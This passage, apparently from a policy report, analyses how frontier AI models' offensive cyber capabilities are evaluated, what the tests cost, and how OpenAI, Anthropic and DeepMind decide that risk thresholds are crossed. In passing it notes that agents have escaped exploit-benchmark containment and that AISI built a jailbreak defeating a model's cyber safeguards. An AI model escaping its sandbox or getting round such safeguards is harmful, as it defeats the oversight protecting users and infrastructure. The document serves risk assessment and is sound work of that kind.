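- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

They then looked for the costly steps in each attack pattern, using timelines of real breaches and experts' estimates of relative costs in past cases. For the third stage, they selected 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs that tested the skills needed for those steps. The last stage is to convert the results into an estimate of how much cheaper the model makes each step.

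Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hard ones. Current models are far stronger, so the breakdown by skill is now more useful than the total. Gemini succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security, which includes hiding from defenders, but in only about 6% of attempts at exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that evaluators concentrated too much on exploitation and neglected evasion, reconnaissance and keeping access to a system. By 2026 the order had reversed, at least in Irregular's short tasks, where GPT-6 Astra was much weaker at evasion than at exploiting flaws. The tests were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that evaluators need to keep reassessing which stages of an attack are important.

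Converting scores to costs is the weakest part of the method. The researchers published success rates and a chart of potential cost reductions, but no measurements of the hours or money an attacker would save. A model that solves 40% of evasion challenges doesn't necessarily make evasion 40% cheaper. The saving could be smaller if a person has to check every answer, or much larger if failed attempts take almost no time or money.

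### From a phishing test to a probability

Jackson and colleagues, at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, propose using Bayesian networks to combine test results with other evidence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with probabilities that describe how each variable depends on the variables that point to it. New evidence about one variable updates the probabilities of the others.

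In a phishing example, the variables include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well AI selects and researches targets, how much of the work it automates, and how well email filters perform. The final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

Jackson and colleagues describe the structure of the network but do not calculate a risk, so some of the numbers in the following example are invented. Two are real and come from a study they cite. In that study, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in personalised messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages from human experts, while 12% clicked on a link in ordinary phishing messages.

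Suppose 20% of phishing emails are of expert quality, and filters let through half of these but only 30% of the rest. The chance that a phishing email leads to a click is:

(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.54) + (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.12) ≈ 8.3%

If a new model writes expert-quality messages in an evaluation, and the assessor therefore raises the expected share of such emails from 20% to 90%, the chance of a click rises to 24.7%. Better filters could more than offset this. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If every company had a filter that good, only 2.75% of the emails would get through.

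| Filters | 20% of emails are expert quality | 90% of emails are expert quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| AI filter, 97.25% effective | 0.6% | 1.4% |

In this example the filter matters more than the attacker's model, and showing which variable matters most is one of the main uses of a Bayesian network. But the whole increase from left to right comes from the assessor's decision to change 20% to 90%. The evaluation showed that the model can write such emails. It gives no reason to choose 90% over 40%, because that share depends on how many criminals use the model. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method yet for turning evaluation results into probabilities.

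To estimate economic damage, the network would need several more variables for the steps between a click and that damage. The FBI's complaint centre received 193,407 complaints about phishing and similar deception in 2024, with reported losses of just over $70 million, or roughly $360 per complaint. Phishing can also give attackers their first access for ransomware or espionage, and those losses probably appear in other categories.

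### Whether attackers adopt what models can do

The most direct criticism of cyber evaluations is that they ignore attackers' incentives. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that attackers adopt a tool when it lowers their costs, lets them reach more victims, is easy to use or helps them evade defences. The tool's impact depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it creates.

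Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models could write fluent phishing emails by late 2022, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reports in 2023. An industry group's count of attacks dropped suddenly after March 2023, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. The supply of addresses had apparently limited scammers more than their writing ability had. They also cite a theory that some scammers deliberately send implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of persuasive writing doesn't measure the skill those scammers use.

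Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three leading chatbots on 100 realistic requests for help with hacking. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered between a third and just over half correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk only moderate because the chatbots mainly helped people with existing skills to use known techniques faster.

They also give the counterargument that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt. Events since then support both their criticism and the counterargument.

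Attackers began adopting AI agents within months. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used a coding agent for data extortion against 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against government agencies, technology companies and other targets. That percentage measures the AI's share of the work, so it is strong evidence of adoption but gives little information about the success rate or the damage. The campaign also shows that a state group found an agent worth using, even though such groups can usually hire skilled people.

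A broader change followed a year later. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. Attackers were using agent software originally designed for red teaming, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agents were faster, more persistent and cheaper than people, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This was close to the NCSC's 2025 forecast that AI would increase the volume of attacks on unpatched systems by 2027.

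The article gives no figure for the rise, and the number of attacks defenders see is an imperfect measure of the number that occur. The NCSC described these agents as "noisy", so defenders probably notice them more often than they notice skilled people using AI quietly.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda were right that adoption can lag behind capability. In 2025 they also wrote that agents often took great skill to build, and that attackers might adopt them more widely if that changed. Ready-made agent software seems to have reduced the skill required. Their assessment of moderate risk applied to chatbots, however, so it provides little reassurance about agents.

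The tests did give some warning. AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones five months before the rise began. AISI estimates that open models take about five months to catch up with the best closed ones, so attackers using open models might have reached a similar level by the time the rise began. One match in timing doesn't prove a connection, and attacks on poorly protected organisations may not need a model that capable.

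More sophisticated attacks may follow. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026) warns that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### Damage to physical plant

To damage a power station or waterworks, an attacker has to do more than get into its computers. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are industrial computers that read sensors and operate equipment such as pumps and valves. They repeat this cycle continually, so a controller may overwrite an attacker's change moments later. The attacker may also change a value that has no effect on the process.

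Knowledge of industrial systems is therefore only part of what an attacker needs. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes an AI system that ranked in the top ten during a large industrial hacking competition. The challenges involved analysing malware, network traffic and software, so the ranking is weak evidence of whether the system could damage a plant. AISI's Cooling Tower range is more relevant because the model has to carry out an attack.

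*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) tested the final stage on real controllers. The researchers connected four commercial PLCs to simulations of four industrial processes and gave an AI agent network access to one controller at a time. The agent received a description of the process and a harmful goal, and had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which variables mattered. A separate record of the simulated process showed whether the harmful condition lasted long enough to count. The researchers ran the test 240 times across five models.

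| How far the agent got | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never obtained a valid reading from the controller | 98 | 41% |
| Obtained a reading, but changed nothing that affected the process | 5 | 2% |
| Changed a relevant variable, but did not sustain the harmful condition | 62 | 26% |
| Sustained the harmful condition | 75 | 31% |

Counting every accepted change to a relevant variable as a success would have raised the number of successes from 75 to 137. An attacker who can't see what the plant is doing has a harder task. Among runs that changed a relevant variable, the share that went on to sustain the condition rose from 44% to 64% when agents could observe the process in more detail.

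The agents succeeded at least once on all 16 combinations of controller and process, and runs averaged about half an hour. This suggests that attackers' lack of specialist knowledge protects industrial equipment less than it used to. But the agents started with access to the controller, which a well-run plant would isolate from outside networks. The simulations also cannot show whether equipment would break, whether staff would take manual control or how long repairs would take. These factors determine the damage and may differ greatly between a small waterworks and a national grid.

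The number of attempted attacks depends partly on politics. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a June 2026 speech in which the head of the NCSC linked about three-quarters of cyber attacks on UK infrastructure to hostile states. States have to consider retaliation as well as their chance of success, so a better model may not lead them to attack more often. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed and scale of hostile activity but thinks it is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals.

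Criminals may respond more directly to lower costs. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the head of the Frontier Model Forum told the US Congress that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government were particularly exposed. Many have weak defences, but until now they may not have been worth a skilled attacker's time.

An attacker can also disrupt essential services without touching industrial machinery, as NotPetya did when it disabled Maersk's ordinary computers. A test of industrial skills would miss this route. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC considers a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware "highly likely" by 2028.

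### Fraud and ransomware at scale

Economic damage can grow even if the most sophisticated attacks get no better. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many companies have relied on "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees, for example, was safe from expert attackers mainly because they were few and had more valuable targets.

A criminal who wants to make money has reason to attack when:

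P(success) × proceeds > cost of an attempt

Suppose a small company would pay a $100,000 ransom and 2% of attempts succeed. Each attempt is then worth $2,000 on average. If an attempt takes $5,000 of skilled labour, the criminal loses money. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $50, the attack becomes profitable at the same success rate, and so do attacks on thousands of similar companies.

The next example compares a small expert group with a criminal who automates simple attacks. The numbers are invented.

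| Attacker | Attempts | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group attacking well-protected companies | 10 | 30% | $5 million | $15 million |
| Automated attacks on small companies | 10,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $40 million |

Tests of peak ability mostly cover the first kind of attack. A model could fail every run on a difficult cyber range and still be good enough for the second kind. To assess this risk, testers would need to measure the cost per success on ordinary, poorly maintained systems and how many targets one person can attack at once. For fraud, they would also need to test whether a model can deceive many people over long conversations.

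Even with automation, fraudsters still need web addresses, ways to receive and launder money, and victims who believe them. Phishing did not obviously increase in 2023 when emails became cheaper to produce, and cheaper break-ins may run into similar obstacles. Irregular, a company that sells security evaluations, replies that a model can change the economics of an attack without automating all of it. Irregular benefits if people take the threat seriously, but the NCSC's evidence of faster and cheaper attacks also supports its argument.

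Some definitions of severe harm can also miss large numbers of small attacks. Five thousand thefts of $200,000 add up to $1 billion, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires losses of that size to come from a single incident. A yearly average, on the other hand, can obscure the risk of a rare catastrophe. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $10 billion attack adds only $10 million to expected annual harm, less than the automated attacks in the example. Assessors therefore need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe separately from the average loss.

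### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can reduce attackers' chance of success by using the same models to find and repair flaws first. Martin reports that the British government planned Project DROMOS as a four-week trial of this approach, then extended it to live government systems, where it found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. By early November 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported an increase in attacks, but those attacks used familiar weaknesses, so the increase does not contradict what the experts had seen.

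A patch protects a system only after the system's owner installs it. The Record reports that the NCSC has warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Each update may also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then look for systems that still have it.

Uneven defences can also make the average success rate of attacks misleading. Suppose 80% of companies use AI to cut attackers' success rate from 10% to 1%, while the other 20% do nothing. If attackers choose targets at random, their overall success rate drops to 2.8%. If they learn to recognise the unprotected companies and attack only those, it returns to 10%.

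The NCSC's annual review says that defenders should keep a "structural advantage" because they can monitor and change their own systems, but warns that this will take investment. David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Both views may be right, but a developer deciding whether to release a model now has to give more weight to the short term.

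Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that offer advanced cyber capabilities to trusted security professionals, to try to give defenders a head start. Meserole cites these programmes as evidence that the abilities that make models dangerous can also strengthen defences. A head start is most useful to organisations whose staff can act on the results, and many small infrastructure operators lack such staff. Britain has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents that may help close this gap.

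Testers could measure part of the defensive benefit by having a model attack a system before and after a defender uses the same model to find and fix the system's flaws. The success rate after the fixes would be a better guide to the risk for organisations that use AI in their defence, and the rate before the fixes would be a better guide for those that don't.

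## What each approach costs and how assessors choose

Cyber testers have to pay to build a test, run the model's computing, have people take part or grade the results, and keep the model away from real systems. They pay most of the building cost once and can spread it over many models, but the other three costs recur with every model they test. Computing is often the smallest of the four, even in the most demanding tests.

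### Building a test and running it

Public CTF challenges take little work to use because other people have already designed and tried them. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the original contestants' solving times also provide a ready-made human baseline. The drawback is that contestants publish their solutions. AISI therefore commissioned private challenges as well, but then had to find people to solve them before it could compare a model with a human.

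A CTF challenge usually needs only a few software containers that can all reach one another. A cyber range needs firewalls between machines, several operating systems, working security tools and documents that give consistent clues about the rest of the network. Software can generate ranges from a stock of known flaws, but Ghanem says consistent clues are hard to produce that way. Ranges built for training people often give players too few choices. Ghanem suspects that good ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

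AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, but only four days in November to test GPT-6.2 Astra on it. Constantin reports that the model's fastest run cost about $50 and its median solve $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was cheaper because it finished sooner, as both cost between $10 and $11 an hour. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would cost about $2,000 in total.

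The article gives no price for the five months of work. If five engineers worked on the range full-time at $12,000 a month each, their time would cost $300,000, about 150 times as much as the 12 runs. That would be $60,000 for each of the five models AISI has tested on Zero Energy so far.

Older models were also cheap to run on ranges. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) takes its figures for The Last Ones from AISI's paper. The best run by Claude Opus 4.6 used 100 million tokens, took about 10 hours and cost about $80. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so a run with the same number of tokens would cost about $400.

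### Paying people

Penetration-testing companies typically charge $100 to $300 an hour, according to *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025). At those rates, two experts probing a model for two weeks would cost $16,000 to $48,000. The AI agent in the same study took over user accounts for an average of $17.47 each.

Human baselines cost a similar amount. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), researchers paid ten professionals a flat $2,000 each for at least ten hours' work, or $20,000 in all. Testers can save this money by estimating how long an expert would need, but estimates vary. For The Last Ones, Bowley uses an estimate of 14 hours, while AISI has estimated 20.

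Controlled trials need many more people. Yu and colleagues paid each of their 40 participants 1,000 yuan, or roughly $145. Detecting a rise in success from 30% to 50% takes 186 people, who would cost about $27,000 at that rate or $372,000 at the rate Lin and colleagues paid. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes 870 people, who would cost between $126,000 and $1.7 million.

Recruitment and grading take further work. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, researchers checked more than 2,000 registrants by hand to get 527 usable teams. They divided these among three groups in each of four fields, which left an average of only 44 teams per group. Yu and colleagues had two experts rate the severity of 128 findings and a third settle disagreements. Two experts also classified 1,131 human interventions in three ways, which required at least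 6,786 judgements.

### Testing on systems that already exist

Testers can avoid building a range by using a real network, but then they have to protect the people who depend on it. Lin and colleagues tested AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 computers. A researcher watched each agent at all times, ready to stop it, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. One 16-hour run cost $291 in model usage and another, with a different mix of models, cost $944. If both people watched throughout at $60 an hour, the study's figure for professional testers, their time would cost $1,920 per run.

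A separate copy of a real system is safer. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks using models to look for weaknesses in a copy of the institute's own research platform, which held no real data. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access, and tried three methods:

- A coding agent reviewed the source code.
- An autonomous agent attacked the running system.
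- A security researcher directed a model, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand.

The code review was the easiest method to set up and produced the most warnings labelled "high" or "critical". But many of the flaws were less serious than labelled or impossible to exploit, and some were compromises the engineers had made on purpose. Only experienced engineers could separate these from the real problems, so the code review took more human time than any other method.

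The other two methods both found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens. Staff time probably cost more, because three teams worked on the project and £1,000 would pay for only 20 hours of an engineer's time at an assumed £50 an hour.

The exercise also produced evidence about detection, which AISI's ranges largely lack. A basic commercial alarm system detected nothing the autonomous agents did, while a more advanced one flagged some of their aggressive behaviour. AISI could test this with little extra work because its copy already had the same defences as the live platform.

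### The approaches compared

The table puts these figures beside the evidence each approach provides. Participant payments exclude recruitment and grading.

| Approach | Building | Running | People | Containment | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | How soon it wears out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Questions and an answer key | Minutes | Few once the key exists | Almost none | The model knows the facts | It will probably fail harder tests | Soon, as models improve and answers leak |
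| CTF challenges | Free if public | About $3,550 for 71 challenges, five attempts each | Free baseline if public, new solvers if private | A few isolated containers | It can solve a puzzle designed to have a solution | Little, if the token budget was small | Cybench: about two years |
| Exploit benchmarks | Real flaws and a reliable scoring program | Up to two hours per task on ExploitGym | Experts to check tasks and odd results | Strict, since agents have escaped | It can exploit real flaws, usually old ones | Little, if the flaw may be unexploitable | ExploitBench: under four months |
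| Cyber ranges | Five months for Zero Energy | About $2,000 for 12 runs | Engineers with scarce skills | Included in the five months | It can carry out a long attack on that network | It could not do so with that budget and scaffold | Zero Energy: on first use for the strongest models |
| Existing systems | Little, if a copy exists | $291 to $944 per 16-hour run | Experts to verify findings | Constant supervision, or a separate copy | It can find flaws in a system people use | Little, if the system may have no findable flaw | As owners fix the flaws |
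| Expert red teaming | Little | Small beside the experts' fees | $100 to $300 an hour | Depends on the tools allowed | Experts can get dangerous help from it | The model or the team was too weak | Slowly, because experts adapt |
| Controlled trials | Tasks and separate working conditions | Eight hours per person in Yu's trial | $145 to $2,000 per participant | Rules and monitoring for people and models | It helps people like the participants | Little, unless the trial was large | When much better models appear |

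A high price does not make a test useful for longer. Success rates on Zero Energy did not distinguish the strongest models even the first time they were tested on it, while Cybench, which other developers can reuse for free, lasted about two years.

### The usual order, and reasons to change it

The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence in which developers start with the assessment that takes the least effort. This is a relative assessment, which takes days because most of the benchmarks are automatic. If developers can't clear the model on that basis, they do a bottleneck assessment, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. If no bottleneck remains, they run a threat simulation. Some models skip the sequence because they were trained with little compute or score far below the best models on general tests.

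This order saves effort because tests that take little work can clear the many models that are nowhere near a threshold. However, a model wrongly cleared at the first stage never reaches the test that would have exposed the mistake. The Forum says developers may therefore send more models to the next stage than necessary, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an extra test.

Developers depart from the sequence when they expect a large jump in ability, because starting with a comparison would waste time. AISI made a similar choice when it designed its first tests in 2023. It often had only a short time with a model before release, so it went almost straight to CTF challenges instead of quizzes.

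An expensive trial may also show which steps stop beginners, and developers can then aim cheaper bottleneck tests at those steps. The Forum considers uplift studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that running one for every model is feasible or informative. It suggests running them periodically and applying the results to representative models.

A developer facing a deadline may add safeguards strong enough for the worst test result it considers plausible, then release the model to a limited group while testing continues. This is reasonable only if the developer can withdraw the model and any harm would build up gradually.

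Early results are sometimes enough to act on. In August 2026, while OpenAI was still benchmarking Astra, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model based on preliminary evaluations. A developer that has already accepted that its model may be dangerous doesn't need more tests to decide whether safeguards are necessary.

Developers also repeat tests during development. The Frontier Model Forum lists three common points for testing: before the developer adds safeguards, after it adds them, and as close to release as possible. Running a test three times instead of once roughly triples the cost of running it but adds little to the cost of building it, which favours automated tests.

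### When an expensive test is worth running

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without further safeguards would cause $100 million of harm on average, and that restricting a harmless one would cost $10 million in lost sales and lost benefits to defenders. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it is the better choice when:

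p × $100 million > (1 − p) × $10 million

This is true whenever *p* is above about 9%. Suppose the assessor puts *p* at 20% after running cheap tests. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of $20 million and restricting it $8 million, so without more evidence the developer should restrict it.

The well-run hacking exercise from the earlier example, which 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones pass, could change that. A failure lowers the belief to about 3%, low enough to release the model. The developer would then bear two expected costs:

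- Releasing a dangerous model that failed the exercise: 0.2 × 0.1 × $100 million = $2 million
- Restricting a harmless model that passed it: 0.8 × 0.3 × $10 million = $2.4 million

The total is $4.4 million instead of $8 million, so the exercise is worth running if it costs no more than $3.6 million, including the cost of any delay to the release.

The much harder exercise, which 40% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones pass, has no value here because neither result would change the developer's decision. A pass would be strong evidence of danger, but the developer already plans to restrict the model. A failure would lower the developer's belief that the model is dangerous only to 13%, still above the 9% threshold for restricting it. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs.

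| Belief after the cheap tests | Best decision without another test | Value of the well-run exercise | Value of the much harder exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | $0 | $0.3 million |
| 5% | Release | $1.65 million | $1.9 million |
| 20% | Restrict | $3.6 million | $0 |
| 60% | Restrict | $0 | $0 |

A very hard test is most useful when the developer is inclined to release the model, because a pass could prevent the release of a dangerous one. When the developer is inclined to restrict the model, a failed test can justify releasing it only if a dangerous model would probably have passed. If the developer puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 1%, the harder exercise is worth about $300,000, the assumed cost of building Zero Energy. A range at that price would barely pay for itself on one model but could be a good investment if used on several.

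This calculation is weak because it depends on the cost of a wrong release, which nobody can estimate well. If that cost is $1 billion instead of $100 million, the developer should restrict any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. With a starting estimate of 20%, the chance would remain above that threshold even if the model failed the well-run exercise. The exercise would then be worth nothing to the developer because it couldn't change the decision. The calculation also covers only the developer's choice about one model. A government may value the same test more because it can use the result to warn defenders.

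### Whether expensive tests give stronger evidence

Assessors often assume that a more expensive test provides stronger evidence. The study by Lin and colleagues supports this assumption. They ran GPT-5 with two scaffolds, their own ARTEMIS and the simpler CyAgent. On Cybench, the model solved 48.6% of the challenges with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. On the university network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. Serious flaws and difficult exploits earned more points.

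A tester who used only the cheap benchmark would have concluded that the better scaffold made no difference. ARTEMIS divides its work into sessions and keeps notes, which helps much more on a large network over many hours than on a short puzzle. Each scaffold ran only once with GPT-5 on the network, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a short test would probably miss this kind of difference.

RAND's uplift trial took months and 157 people, yet most of its completion results were not statistically significant. Agents using newer models later solved all the same challenges for less than $20. That test gave a clearer answer about whether a beginner could now carry out these attacks, although the trial was designed to measure something else, which was how much AI helps people.

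Spending more on a test strengthens the evidence when it adds something important to real attacks that the cheaper test lacks, such as a large network or many hours of work. It also adds parts that can fail. Zero Energy still had its router error after five months of work.

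## How developers and governments decide that a threshold is crossed

Assessors weigh the results of several tests together because no single test can establish whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. This process does not specify how much evidence is enough, who bears the burden of proof or what to do when results conflict.

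The evidence about a new model is usually incomplete, so the decision often depends on the burden of proof. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. A company that restricts models only on proof of danger would release this one, but a company that requires proof of safety would not. In the earlier example, the developer should restrict any model with more than about a 9% chance of being dangerous, which is much closer to requiring proof of safety.

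### From "cannot rule out" to "we believe"

OpenAI has used both standards for its own models within a year.

| Date | Model | Cyber rating | Grounds OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | Very capable, but not yet at a threshold that OpenAI expected models to cross soon |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | No definitive evidence, but OpenAI could not rule it out |
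| August 7, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Possibly Critical | Early results too strong to rule it out |
| September 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | OpenAI believed that the model met the threshold |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the fullest account of the precautionary approach. OpenAI studied cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through to its goal, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It tested for these skills with professional-level CTF challenges, its own cyber range, and CVE-Bench, a benchmark of flaws in web applications. For each test it set a "canary threshold", a result that a High model should be able to reach.

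OpenAI calls success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, so a model that fails any of them does not qualify. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, but OpenAI said this fell short of proof because CTF challenges follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the range lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. The company applied the High safeguards anyway. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious in public, and Fortune (2026) quotes him calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

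The method may clear models too easily. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it can automate either whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Yet OpenAI would clear a model that excelled at finding flaws but failed on the cyber range, because it would miss one canary threshold. OpenAI argues that past attackers needed all three skills. However, a human attacker could supply the missing skill, and past attackers had no such model to help with the other two.

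Small differences can also affect the rating. OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test meant to measure consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. Each model had three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the gap is about three runs, which chance could easily produce. The improvement on the cyber range was larger, from eight of 15 scenarios to 12.

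In Irregular's tests, however, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the long CyScenarioBench attacks, and it did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex at finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%). Irregular also says that its evaluations had shown signs that models were approaching the threshold before any major developer announced it. Both can be true, because a model can make attacks easier without completing a whole one. OpenAI asked only whether it could rule out a High rating, so the failures on CyScenarioBench made little difference. They would have counted heavily against that rating if OpenAI had required proof of danger.

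OpenAI began with the same standard for Astra and acted without waiting for a firmer finding. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company isolated its test environments, strengthened protection of the model's weights and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security rules.

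By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence for a positive finding. The strongest evidence came from tests on a browser and an operating system, in which OpenAI's experts could supervise the model, Astra, but not give it ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra first took over the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Without that check, OpenAI might have counted the first attack as a success against a hardened target.

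When scoring Astra on ExploitGym, OpenAI also checked that each exploit used the intended flaw, so the scoring fault in the July runs does not undermine the result.

Irregular found that Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, a result that still has to be reconciled with OpenAI's. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents), whereas Irregular tested it without public internet access. When one team succeeds and another fails, the success should usually count for more, because a threshold concerns what a model can do under good conditions. It should not count for more if it depended on cheating or on a target weaker than the testers believed.

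OpenAI still had to interpret its own threshold. One of the two ways to reach Critical is to build zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI describes expert-led successes against one browser and one operating system, but does not say how many systems count as "many". Its biological assessments are easier to check. For example, it set a provisional Critical score of 0.600 on a test of predicting how well altered virus shells package genetic material, and Astra scored 0.528. OpenAI gives no such scores for the Critical cyber level, so outsiders cannot tell what results would have changed its rating.

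### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic responds to cyber risk mainly by restricting who can use a model. When the company introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its scaling policy no longer had a cyber threshold, but it still limited the model to a small group. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, although the two models had performed similarly in AISI's tests. The Decoder took this as a sign that Anthropic might have been too cautious. Later evidence supports Anthropic's decision, because it showed that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

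The safeguards on GPT-5.5 were also in doubt. AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. When a public release depends on safeguards, evidence about them is at least as necessary as evidence about the model.

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 treats cyber and biological risk differently. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic judges the model against its thresholds and concludes that it could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but cannot replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. For cyberattacks, Anthropic describes the model as its strongest yet and explains the safeguards, but does not say that the model has crossed a threshold.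 Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" because the model is more capable, and accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless work.

Anthropic kept this approach for its next release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a single model in two forms. Fable has strong cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. According to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the system card covers cyber in a separate chapter from the scaling policy evaluations.

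With this approach, Anthropic doesn't have to argue over whether a target is "hardened" or an improvement "significant". It can also tighten or loosen access gradually instead of moving a model from one category to another. But the approach makes Anthropic less accountable. Critics can compare OpenAI's decision with a threshold written in advance, whereas Anthropic could widen access to Mythos without having to explain why a threshold no longer applied.

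A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". A browser exploit could be direct evidence that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level, but DeepMind would also need to estimate who would use such an exploit, how often and with what damage. DeepMind's threshold is more closely tied to the harm that matters, but two assessors who agreed on every test result could still disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

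### What outside testers can check

Developers have a conflict of interest when they grade their own models. They choose the tests, decide how hard to try to elicit the model's abilities and interpret the results, and a higher rating can delay a product or drive customers away. A company can still decide against this interest, as OpenAI did when it delayed parts of its Astra model's development and release. But the same leadership that had an interest in avoiding delay also decided that the new safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the Critical rating.

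Decisions about whether a model has crossed a threshold usually draw on outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for it. Outside assessors can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, and supply expertise that the developer lacks.

AISI tested the Astra models on the Zero Energy range with its own method. Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support the Critical rating of both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack from a broad goal, which is a separate way to reach Critical from the browser and operating system tests. This was more informative than another browser test would have been, because a mistake in OpenAI's set-up could not have caused AISI's result. The reservations about the range's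 missing patches and defenders still apply.

AISI published its supporting results for GPT-6 Astra on December 1, three months after OpenAI released the model. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, from November 10 to 13, but the results were not public until two weeks after the model went on sale.

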